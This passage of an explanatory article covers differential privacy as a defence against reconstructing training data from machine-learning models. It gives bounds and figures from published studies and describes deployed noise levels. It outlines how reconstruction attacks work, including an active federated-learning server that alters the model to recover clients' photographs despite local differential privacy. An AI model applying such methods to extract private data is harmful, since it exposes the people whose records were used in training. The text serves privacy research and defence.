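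The limits also concern worst-case datasets, and an operator can reduce *d* by starting from a model trained on public data. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) took a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on small photographs. Its accuracy was 93.9% without noise, 91.3% with *ε* = 100, 89.1% with *ε* = 10 and 61.9% with *ε* = 1. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the noise often reduces performance significantly, and that the results depend heavily on settings such as the clipping limit and the batch size.

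### Does preventing reconstruction take less noise?

An attacker who wants to rebuild a photograph has to learn much more than one who wants to know whether it was in the training data. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes turn this into a guarantee. Let *κ* be the attacker's chance of success without seeing the release. If the release is *ε*-differentially private, meaning that *δ* is 0, the chance of success after seeing it is at most *κ*e^*ε*. For *N* equally likely records, an earlier result that they cite gives a tighter limit on exact recovery:

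e^*ε* / (*N* + e^*ε* − 1).

| What the attacker has to guess | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 5 | *ε* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no diagnosis | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| A four-digit number | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% |
| A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with all pixel values equally likely | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The first row is Dinur and Nissim's setting, in which each secret is a single bit. Protecting such secrets takes a small *ε*, so aiming only to prevent reconstruction does not allow less noise. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes also prove, conversely, that a mechanism must be differentially private if it prevents exact reconstruction well enough for every pair of candidate records.

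The last row is too optimistic for real photographs, which are far more predictable than random pixels. An attacker who has narrowed a photograph to ten candidates starts with *κ* = 10%. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) argues that a reconstruction guarantee may mean little unless we know how well the attacker could do without the release.

Hayes and colleagues derived a sharper limit directly from the noise in DP-SGD. When every record takes part in all *T* rounds, it becomes

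Φ(Φ⁻¹(*κ*) + √*T*/*z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Suppose a photograph shows a licence plate with four unknown digits, and the operator accepts a 1% chance that an attacker recovers them. A noise multiplier of 0.72√*T* is enough, about one-eleventh of the 8.06√*T* needed for *ε* = 0.5 and *δ* = one in a million. But with this smaller amount of noise, an attacker deciding between two equally likely diagnoses could be right up to 92% of the time.

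The limit is realistic for a very well-informed attacker. Hayes and colleagues gave their attacker every noisy gradient, all the other training records and a list of candidates for the missing one. In each round, the attacker subtracted the known records' gradients from the noisy gradient and measured how strongly each candidate's clipped gradient correlated with what remained. It then added up each candidate's scores over the rounds and picked the candidate with the highest total. With ten candidates, this simple method came close to the limit. A real server seldom has all the other records, so it would usually do worse.

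Without a list of candidates, reconstruction was much harder. A gradient-matching attack on noisy gradients began to work well only at an *ε* between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small colour photographs. In 2022, Chuan Guo and colleagues proved that the average squared error of a reconstruction is at least on the order of 1/(4(e^*ε* − 1)). With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is about 0.15 at *ε* = 1 but only 0.00001 at *ε* = 10. The bound therefore guarantees almost no error at noise levels where the attack still fails badly. Better attacks may exist, so this failure does not prove that an *ε* of 100 is safe.

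### The same *ε* can give different protection

Hayes and colleagues also fixed *ε* at 4 and the number of rounds at 100, then varied the batch size, adjusting the noise to keep *ε* constant. With ten candidates, the limit on the attacker's success was about 20% when batches contained 1% of the records and about 35% when they contained 99%. Their attack succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, respectively. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023) explains this difference and extends such limits to ImageNet-scale training.

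The type of noise matters too. Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, compared Gaussian noise with noise that changes a gradient's direction but keeps its length. When the two were matched on a standard measure of differential privacy, directional noise protected better against gradient matching but gave less accurate models. They recommend comparing defences by *Bayes' capacity*, the largest factor by which a release can raise an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try. In their tests, it tracked reconstruction better than *ε* and *δ*.

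Tan and colleagues prefer to measure leakage by mutual information, because they think an attacker wants the whole local dataset rather than one best guess. They prove that the smallest typical error an attacker can achieve depends on how many bits the updates reveal. Halving that error takes one more bit for each number in the data, or 3,072 bits for a small colour photograph. An operator can limit the total leakage by capping the leakage per step and the number of steps. Like other limits on mutual information, this one covers the average case and not the worst case.

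Differential privacy with a small *ε* limits every attack on a single record, including reconstruction, so Tan and colleagues go too far when they also write that it cannot defend against reconstruction. Experiments by Hayes and colleagues show that a large *ε* does not determine how much protection remains.

Local differential privacy with a large *ε* can fail to prevent reconstruction. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which an active server reconstructs the main subject of clients' photographs from clipped, noisy gradients at *ε* = 10. Earlier active attacks failed against this defence because they packed so much information into the gradient that clipping removed most of it. The new attack alters the model so that the gradient carries only the photograph's main subject, which gives the gradient a smaller norm, so clipping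 removes less. It also creates gradient entries whose true value is zero, so they contain only noise. The server uses these entries to measure the noise and filter it out of the background.

The attack is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, because *ε* = 10 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. Clients could not easily use a smaller *ε* either. According to You and colleagues, noise at *ε* = 10 already raised the loss by up to 57% in one earlier system and changed accuracy by up to 24% in another. At *ε* = 1, the change in accuracy reached 52%.

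### Noise levels in deployed models

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. Google trained it centrally using DP-SGD, with an *ε* of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens and a *δ* of about one in ten billion. Google judges it to be about as useful as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier.

Federated keyboard models have had weaker guarantees, though these cover everything a phone contributes rather than just one piece of text. In 2023, Zheng Xu and colleagues at Google reported more than 20 deployed models with *ρ* between 0.2 and 2. With *δ* = one in a million, these values correspond to *ε* between about 3.5 and 12.5 under the conversion in the survey by Dwork and colleagues. At *ρ* = 2, an attacker's chance of recovering a secret is at most 4% for a four-digit number and 98% for a yes-or-no answer,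 according to the limit derived by Hayes and colleagues.

These figures describe what someone could learn from the trained models. In Google's system, the server added the noise after the phones sent their updates, so the guarantee did not limit what the server could learn from those updates. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation.
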